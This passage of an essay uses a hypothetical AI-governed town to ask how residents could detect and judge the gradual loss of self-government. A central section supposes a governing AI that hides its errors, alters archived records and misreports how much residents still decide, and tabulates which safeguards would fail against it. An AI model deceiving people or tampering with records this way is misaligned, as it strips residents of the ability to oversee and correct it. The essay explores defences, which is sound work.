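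Researchers can look for leaked dates, but Luo and colleagues warn that later social values may also have leaked in and would be difficult to detect. Levine and colleagues used a modern AI model to judge talkie's answers during training, and accept that this inevitably shaped its behaviour. A smaller version started answering in numbered lists. The researchers also found that modern AI transcription tends to insert modern facts into old documents. If the governing AI transcribed the minutes and judged the answers of a founders' model, the model might express the AI's opinions in the founders' vocabulary, without any wrong dates for researchers to find.

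People who left no text are missing from any such model. Almost 98% of TypewriterLM's training text comes from books in Harvard's libraries, with an emphasis on American publications. Göttlich and colleagues cite the argument that these models reflect the gaps in what archives kept, what libraries digitized and which languages dominated. The models can also reproduce their sources' prejudices. Kocur's, for example, produce antisemitic statements. In the town, a model built from the minutes would contain almost nothing about a nurse who worked nights and never came to a meeting.

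Such a model could be cheap, though. Kocur, an independent researcher in Warsaw, trained his three small ones for about $104. The town could use a founders' model as a guide to the documents. A student might ask it why the school committee argued about lunch money, get three plausible reasons, and then search the letters and minutes for each. Her evidence would come from those documents, since the model's answer alone would be a guess about what someone of the time might have written.

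### Old AI models as witnesses

An ordinary AI model is also a product of its date, and the essay *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* calls language models historical texts themselves. Besides the first-year copy for judging the present town, residents could keep a version from every tenth year, each with its own fingerprint, and ask them all what a town meeting is for. If the first version answered that the meeting decides things and the fifth answered that it keeps residents informed, residents would have caught a change that happened too slowly for anyone to notice.

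Researchers don't seem to have tried this over any long period, so we can only infer its value. One advantage over a historical language model is that nobody has to reconstruct a stored model from scraps. But the disadvantages are serious. Later versions could inherit a gap in the first version's aims, and their agreement would look reassuring. Answers also vary a little by chance, so residents would have to ask each question many times before they blamed a difference on drift. They would also need to keep computers that could run the old versions. Storing a model that someone else had built would help with the first problem, since it would probably have different gaps.

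### People who live outside the system

Ecologists can learn what a sea would be like with less fishing by studying marine reserves, where governments ban or restrict it. Unlike an old catch record, a reserve has living fish, so ecologists can observe things that nobody thought to write down. A community that kept governing itself without the AI would be a similar reference for the town, and visitors could learn to run a meeting by joining one.

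Like any neighbouring town, the community could lose some of the practice. The people who chose to join would also differ from those who didn't, so their enjoying a meeting would not prove that everyone else would. Its neighbours would also have to tolerate it. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who worked on both talkie and the gradual disempowerment paper, said that it is fine for the Amish to live nearby partly because their growing numbers won't matter for decades. He imagined a later economy, short of land and energy, that came to see a small group living in comfort on their own acre as "criminally decadent". In such an economy, a reference community would survive only as long as somebody powerful was willing to pay for it.

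Using a community as a reference raises an ethical problem because people, unlike fish, might object to being part of a comparison. Suppose the AI's hospital catches 95 of every 100 cancers early and the community's own clinic catches 85. Ten more of every 100 cancer patients would then be diagnosed late so that people elsewhere could see what self-government looks like. Adults might accept that because of their religion or because they enjoy debate. Their children would not have chosen it, and a town that discouraged them from leaving so that it could remain a reference would be using them.

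Much of this burden is avoidable, because the community needs to be separate only in what the town wants to compare. It could send its patients to the AI's hospital and still decide for itself which roads to mend. Its members should be free to leave, and the town should help pay for their roads, since it benefits from their example. But every service the community borrows makes it more dependent on the AI, and open borders let visitors bring in the AI's idea of normal. A community that is entirely fair to its members would probably be a somewhat less accurate reference, but the fairness seems worth it.

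### A mistaken AI and one that hides its errors

The governing AI in the town is well-meaning, but its builders could be wrong about that. Safeguards that work against honest mistakes may fail against an AI that conceals them:

| Safeguard | AI is mistaken but honest | AI hides its errors |
|---|---|---|
| Dated fingerprints | Expose accidental changes | Work if people published them before any tampering, where the AI can't reach |
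| Separate copies | Protect against loss and bad conversions | Work if at least one custodian doesn't depend on the AI |
| Repeated surveys | Work even if the AI runs them | Work only if people ask the questions and count the answers |
| Historical language models | Help people find their way into the documents | Unreliable if the AI prepared the text or the training |
| Older AI models | Reveal drift, but share the first version's gaps | Unreliable, since an early version may hide the same things |
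| Outside communities | Keep the practice alive for comparison | Work if residents can visit and talk freely |

If the AI were honest but mistaken, the founders' own documents and a repeated survey would provide most of the protection, as long as someone published the comparison regularly. The AI could run nearly all of this itself, but it should not write the summaries alone, because a system that underrates town meetings will tend to leave them out even if it is honest. A dozen residents could read a random sample of the original minutes each year and list what the AI's summary had missed. Fingerprints and spare copies would mainly protect against accidents.

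An AI that hid its errors would call for a different combination. Residents would need fingerprints of the records printed before the AI took charge of the archive, copies held by custodians it does not supply, and a computer it does not run to check the copies against the fingerprints. *Witnessd*, a proposal for proving how someone wrote a document, explains that such evidence cannot prevent forgery, but anyone who disputes it has to allege a particular method and time, which others can then test. For example, if newspapers in five countries had printed the fingerprint of the founders' minutes, an AI that called the minutes a forgery would have to explain how somebody had altered those newspapers.

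*Witnessd* assumes that nobody has compromised all the public reference points at once. If a single AI ran every town, library and newspaper, that assumption would fail, and so would every safeguard here. A fingerprint taken after the AI has altered a file also protects only the altered version, so the town would have to set up the safeguards while it still trusted the AI and saw little need for them.

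Even if records of the past were perfectly preserved, such an AI could still misreport the present. It could show residents the founders' complete minutes and tell them that they decide just as much today. Residents could check this by voting against its advice, as they would to test a revived meeting, and seeing whether the vote took effect. An outside community could help by sending a few people who know what a binding vote looks like.

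## Whether the earlier state deserves to be the standard

Suppose the safeguards work, and a resident of the town's fifth cohort has an accurate record showing that the practice of deciding things together has fallen from 100 to 33 since the AI took over. She knows that the town was not always like this, but she still has to work out whether she should mind.

### Detecting a change and judging it

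A baseline can show that something has changed, and people can also use it as the standard for judging whether the change was bad. Old catch records seem to do both for snapper, but only because nearly everyone already agrees that more snapper would be better. A count of people smoking in restaurants would also show a steep fall since the 1960s, but hardly anyone would want to reverse it.

The resident can call the fall in the town's practice a loss only if deciding things together was worth doing and nothing as good has replaced it. For evidence, she could check whether neighbours who rarely decide anything together still help each other, or whether residents manage to get the AI's mistakes corrected. The 67% figure doesn't measure either of these.

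The founding year is the right baseline for measuring how much of the practice has gone, but the self-governing neighbour is a better one for judging how much harm the AI did, because the practice might have faded without it. The neighbour was at 59 after five generations. If the practice would have declined as slowly here without the AI, the AI accounts for only the fall from 59 to 33.

### Memories that flatter the past

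Older residents who say the town used to be better may be misremembering it. Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, collected 177 survey questions about moral change that representative samples of Americans answered between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of the questions, most people said morality had declined, and the share who said so did not change significantly over the 70 years. People in 59 other countries answered 58 similar questions, with much the same result.

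In 2021 the researchers asked 387 people how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people in general were at different times. These are the average ratings:

| Time | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 40 years before the respondent was born | 5.05 |
| 20 years before the respondent was born | 5.14 |
| Year the respondent was born | 5.13 |
| 20 years after the respondent was born | 4.96 |
| 2021 | 4.27 |

Respondents of every age thought that the decline had begun at about the time they were born.

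To find out whether people really had become worse, Mastroianni and Gilbert gathered 107 questions that survey organizations had asked Americans repeatedly between 1965 and 2020 about the present, such as "Were you treated with respect all day yesterday?" The answers barely changed, and on average the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation in them. The researchers conclude that the decline is probably an illusion. They suggest it could arise because people pay more attention to bad news about others than to good news, and because bad memories fade faster than good ones. As this explanation predicts, respondents thought the people they knew personally had become better since 2005, though the researchers accept that there could be other reasons for that.

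Protzko and Schooler (2019), in *Kids these days*, found a similar pattern in what adults think of children. The Americans they surveyed believed, on average, that children respect their elders less and enjoy reading less than they used to. Well-read people were especially sure that children enjoy reading less. The average respondent saw no decline in intelligence, but more intelligent respondents did, although American children's test scores have been rising. In an experiment, the researchers randomly told adults that they had done very well or very badly on a test of how well read they were. Those told they had done badly remembered enjoying reading less as children, and this slightly reduced their complaints about children today. Protzko and Schooler say they cannot rule out real declines in some traits.

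If people project their present selves onto the past, a founder who still loves meetings will remember a town full of people who loved them too, while one who has come to prefer quiet evenings may remember that nobody cared much about meetings. Depending on the founder, relying on memory could therefore mean missing a real loss or believing in one that never happened.

These studies also weaken Dannevig's method of comparing the old with the young, at least for values. Mastroianni and Gilbert found that older people perceived more moral decline than younger people only because they were describing more years, and that both groups perceived the same rate of decline per year. Opinions about the town's meetings might therefore change steadily with age, as the fishers' opinions about the cod did, even if the meetings had not changed.

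The flat ratings for the years before birth fit shifting baseline syndrome fairly well. People may overestimate how much has gone wrong in their own lifetimes and not know what changed before. A 30-year-old resident might complain that meetings were livelier when she was 10, and assume they had always been about that lively until then. She could be overestimating the change since she was 10 and underestimating the change before that.

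All this is a reason to treat old people's testimony as a lead to check against records made at the time. Mastroianni and Gilbert could do that only because survey organizations had kept asking about the present. But such records are easy to misread. Astral Codex Ten's *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?* points out that most of the repeated questions cover only about 2000 to 2015. The one series from the 1960s asks whether there is anywhere near home where people would be afraid to walk alone at night. The share saying yes was 34% then and is 37% now, although violent crime is about two and a half times as common. The blogger suggests that the share barely rose because many people moved to the suburbs, where they felt as safe as they once had in the city.

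The blogger also found that the share of people who think others can be trusted fell from about 45% to about 30% over roughly 50 years, in a series that the study counted as showing negligible change. Both descriptions can be correct, because people disagree so much in any one year that even a steady fall of 15 points explains only about 0.8% of the variation in their answers.

The town's erosion would look just as negligible. Suppose 50% of residents cast a binding vote on something in the first year of a generation and 40% do so in the last, a loss of a fifth. The year would explain about 0.3% of the variation, close to the average that Mastroianni and Gilbert took as a sign of stability. Readers of the town's surveys should look at how far the percentages have moved as well as how much variation the year explains.

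### Who chose the year

Even with accurate records, somebody has to decide which of them to treat as the baseline. Alleway and colleagues warn that people shocked by present damage may imagine an untouched landscape that never existed and expect to restore it. Colonizers have also used the idea of a pristine past to justify taking land, by casting Indigenous communities as primitive, lazy or destructive. In most cases, Alleway and colleagues write, biodiversity declined after others took over places that Indigenous people had been using sustainably and began to use them more intensively.

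A fairly recent arrival can also come to seem traditional. European colonists introduced animals and plants from home to make their settlements feel familiar. In many places, people still stock rivers and lakes with invasive fish for recreation, despite the damage to other species, and some regard this as a legitimate part of their culture. In the same way, the founders might defend a summer fair as ancient even though it began 20 years before the AI.

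The choice of baseline year can turn a gain into a loss. Suppose 60 people came to a typical town meeting for decades, but 120 came in the year before the AI took over because of a fight about a bridge. A generation later, 66 people come. Attendance is 45% lower than in the year before the AI took over, but 10% higher than the usual level. The founding record should therefore cover many years, although the last one will probably be the best documented and best remembered.

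It is also hard to say whose values the record would preserve. A vote of 41 to 38 shows what 79 people thought, and the nurse who worked nights was not among them. Alleway and colleagues note that archives favour some stories and storytellers over others. Even a survey of everybody could mislead if the archivist kept only the average. If half the founders valued meetings at 150 and the other half at 50, the average would be 100, a value none of them held. It would be better to keep each answer, including those of founders who were glad to see the meetings go.

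The founders' actions also complicate the question, because they told the survey they valued deciding things together but let the AI take over one decision after another. They may have valued it less than they said, or they may have approved each step because it was small, without ever choosing to give up most of the practice. The record would be much more useful if it included their reasons for each step.

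A baseline that is too low causes the opposite error, as when people mistake a returning species for an invader. If people believed an AI had always run their town, they might see neighbours who resumed binding votes as a faction trying to seize power from it.

### What earlier generations would have thought

A fair record might show that nearly all the founders would have disliked the present town, but most generations would probably dislike something important about their successors. The blogger at Astral Codex Ten imagines an American born in 1940 who learned that morality meant going to church and staying chaste until marriage. By 2020, church membership had fallen from 75% to 50% and the rate of premarital sex had risen from 20% to 75%. She can remember the past accurately and be right that morals have declined by her standards, but people born later don't share those standards. The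 blogger also cites the Roman historian Livy, who complained about the declining morals of his day. The older customs he might have missed include a husband's legal right to kill his wife if he caught her drinking.

Hunter-gatherers would have had good reason to object to farming societies, which brought more inequality, slavery and disease. The values of the people who took up farming seem to have changed largely because they had a new way of getting food, probably without their deciding beforehand that they approved of these results. Modern people would agree with the hunter-gatherers about slavery but not about living in one place. An ancestor's disapproval is therefore a reason to examine what she objected to, but the objection still has to be justified on its own merits.

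The farming case also shows that people can end up worse off without losing any freedom to choose. No group of hunter-gatherers could ever decide whether the world should take up farming. The town's residents did have some control on a small scale, because they could vote on the roads and the school, and that control has declined.

Sometimes it is hard to tell whether an ancestor was right. Protzko and Schooler, in *What I Didn't Grow Up With Is Dangerous*, quote Socrates' complaint that writing would "create forgetfulness in the learners' souls", and note that hardly anyone complains about writing today. That could mean Socrates was wrong, or that people's memories did get worse and they no longer know what they are missing. Most people who can read would consider writing worthwhile even if it did weaken memory, since they can see what it has given them.

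Losing power can also be worthwhile. As industry grew, European aristocrats lost much of their influence, but many did not become poorer, and most other people gained. Few people now see their decline as a tragedy. People might likewise lose power to AI systems gradually and peacefully and still live well, as retired people live on their savings. The law might protect them, as it protects individuals who are much weaker than the rest of society combined. If some AI systems turned out to have interests that matter morally, their gains would count too.

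This is a serious argument against treating every loss of power as a harm, and the residents' good roads support it. But the aristocrats lost power to other people and kept a share of it, eventually as voters, whereas everyone in the town loses it to the same AI. The law protects a retired woman partly because people like her can enforce it as judges, police officers and voters. If the AI ran the courts and the police, residents would depend on its goodwill to protect them from its own mistakes.

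### Contentment on both sides

If later residents answer that they like the town as it is, whatever the founders would have thought, their contentment is weak evidence that the town is good. Like the villagers' grandchildren, who had never heard of the summer fair, they may be content only because they have never had anything else. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when it has adjusted to what is available, so that people no longer want what they cannot have. The usual illustration is the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour.

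*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a study of Californian electricity customers that suggests how strongly people can prefer what they are used to. One group had a much more reliable supply than the other, and researchers offered both the same six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with the reliable supply, 60.2% chose what they already had, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service. In the other group, 58.3% preferred their unreliable service and 5.8% chose the reliable one. Both choices may have been sensible if the groups differed in other ways. For example, people used to power cuts may already have bought lamps and generators. But a pollster who asked only one group would have concluded that most customers had the service that suited them.

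The same doubt applies to the founders. They had known only a town where residents had to argue about the roads because nobody else would mend them, so they may have learned to enjoy what they couldn't avoid. If the fifth cohort's contentment counts for little, the founders' fondness for meetings can't count for much more.

People who have lived under both arrangements are better placed to judge, though not perfectly, because they knew one of them first. In the town, only the founders have lived under both. What they said ten years after the AI took over is therefore better evidence than what they said on the first day. A founding record that closed that day would leave out their later judgment.

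Some reasons for a preference hold up however the preference arose. A founder might say that meetings let residents notice and undo their mistakes, and whether that is true doesn't depend on her having grown up with meetings. It is also a fairly strong reason to care about this practice in particular. Residents who govern themselves can vote to have fewer meetings, but once they have stopped governing themselves, they have no comparable way to bring meetings back unless the AI agrees. So even people who don't enjoy meetings have some reason to keep enough of them to be able to change their minds, though not necessarily as many as the founders had.

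### Whether 100 was the right number

Bostrom and Ord proposed a test of whether people favour a state of affairs only because it already exists. They applied it to human intelligence, asking people who think that raising it would have bad consequences overall, as many do, whether lowering it would be good. Someone who thinks both changes would be bad has to explain why the present level is the best. A quantity that can vary widely usually has only a few best points, so it would be a coincidence if the present level were one of them.

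A defender of the founders' town says that falling below 100 made it worse. To apply the test, we ask her whether rising above 100 would have made it better, for example if residents had also voted on the choir's programme and the bakery's opening hours. If she says yes, she passes the test but has no special reason to aim for 100, since more would be better still. If she says no, she has to explain why the founders had exactly the right amount.

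She might say that they found it by trial and error, dropping the meetings nobody came to and adding others when a decision went badly. Bostrom and Ord consider a similar argument, that evolution might have set a human trait at its best level, and reply that people now live in very different conditions from those in which the trait evolved. The founders' meetings likewise suited a town without an AI to mend its roads. She might also say that letting the practice decline is risky, because residents may need it if the AI turns out to have a fault. That is a better argument, but it supports having a margin of safety, which could be more or less than 100.

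Some philosophers hold that an outcome is bad only if it is worse for some particular person. On that view it isn't clear who has suffered the loss. Nobody in the fifth cohort ever had as much say as the founders did, and most would not exist if the AI had never come, because their grandparents would have led different lives and met different people. The residents could still have a reason to revive the practice, because people now alive could be better off with more say.

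The test also applies to the contented fifth cohort. If they think that both less say and more say would be bad, they have to explain why their current level of 33 is exactly right. They can't say that they chose it, because it is what remained after five generations of decline. Whoever set the weight that the AI's aims give to the founding record would have to justify that amount too.

Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognize. Bostrom and Ord themselves note that it is less conclusive for large changes, because a wide range is more likely to contain a best point. There could easily be one between 33 and 100, since meetings take up evenings and at some point another one isn't worth the time. Someone who thinks that 33 is too little and 100 too much doesn't have to explain a coincidence, only roughly where in between she would stop,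 and why.

Bostrom and Ord also offer a second version of the test, which residents could use without consulting the founders. Suppose a flood closes the town hall for ten years, which would reduce the practice from 33 to 20. To compensate, residents give each street a binding vote on its own repairs, which keeps the practice at 33. When the hall reopens, the practice will rise to about 45 unless they abolish the street votes. If they would rather keep the votes, then street votes would probably have been a good idea even without a flood, and the residents' earlier satisfaction with 33 was mostly habit. If they would abolish the votes to get their evenings back, their preference for 33 looks more considered.

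Bostrom and Ord consider that people might keep a change just because they had got used to it, but think this would seldom matter much. It could matter a great deal for the town, because after ten years the street votes would be as familiar as the empty meetings had been. Residents could instead try the votes for a few months, without waiting for a flood. That might not be long enough for them to get good at it, but they would probably still remember the town as it was before.
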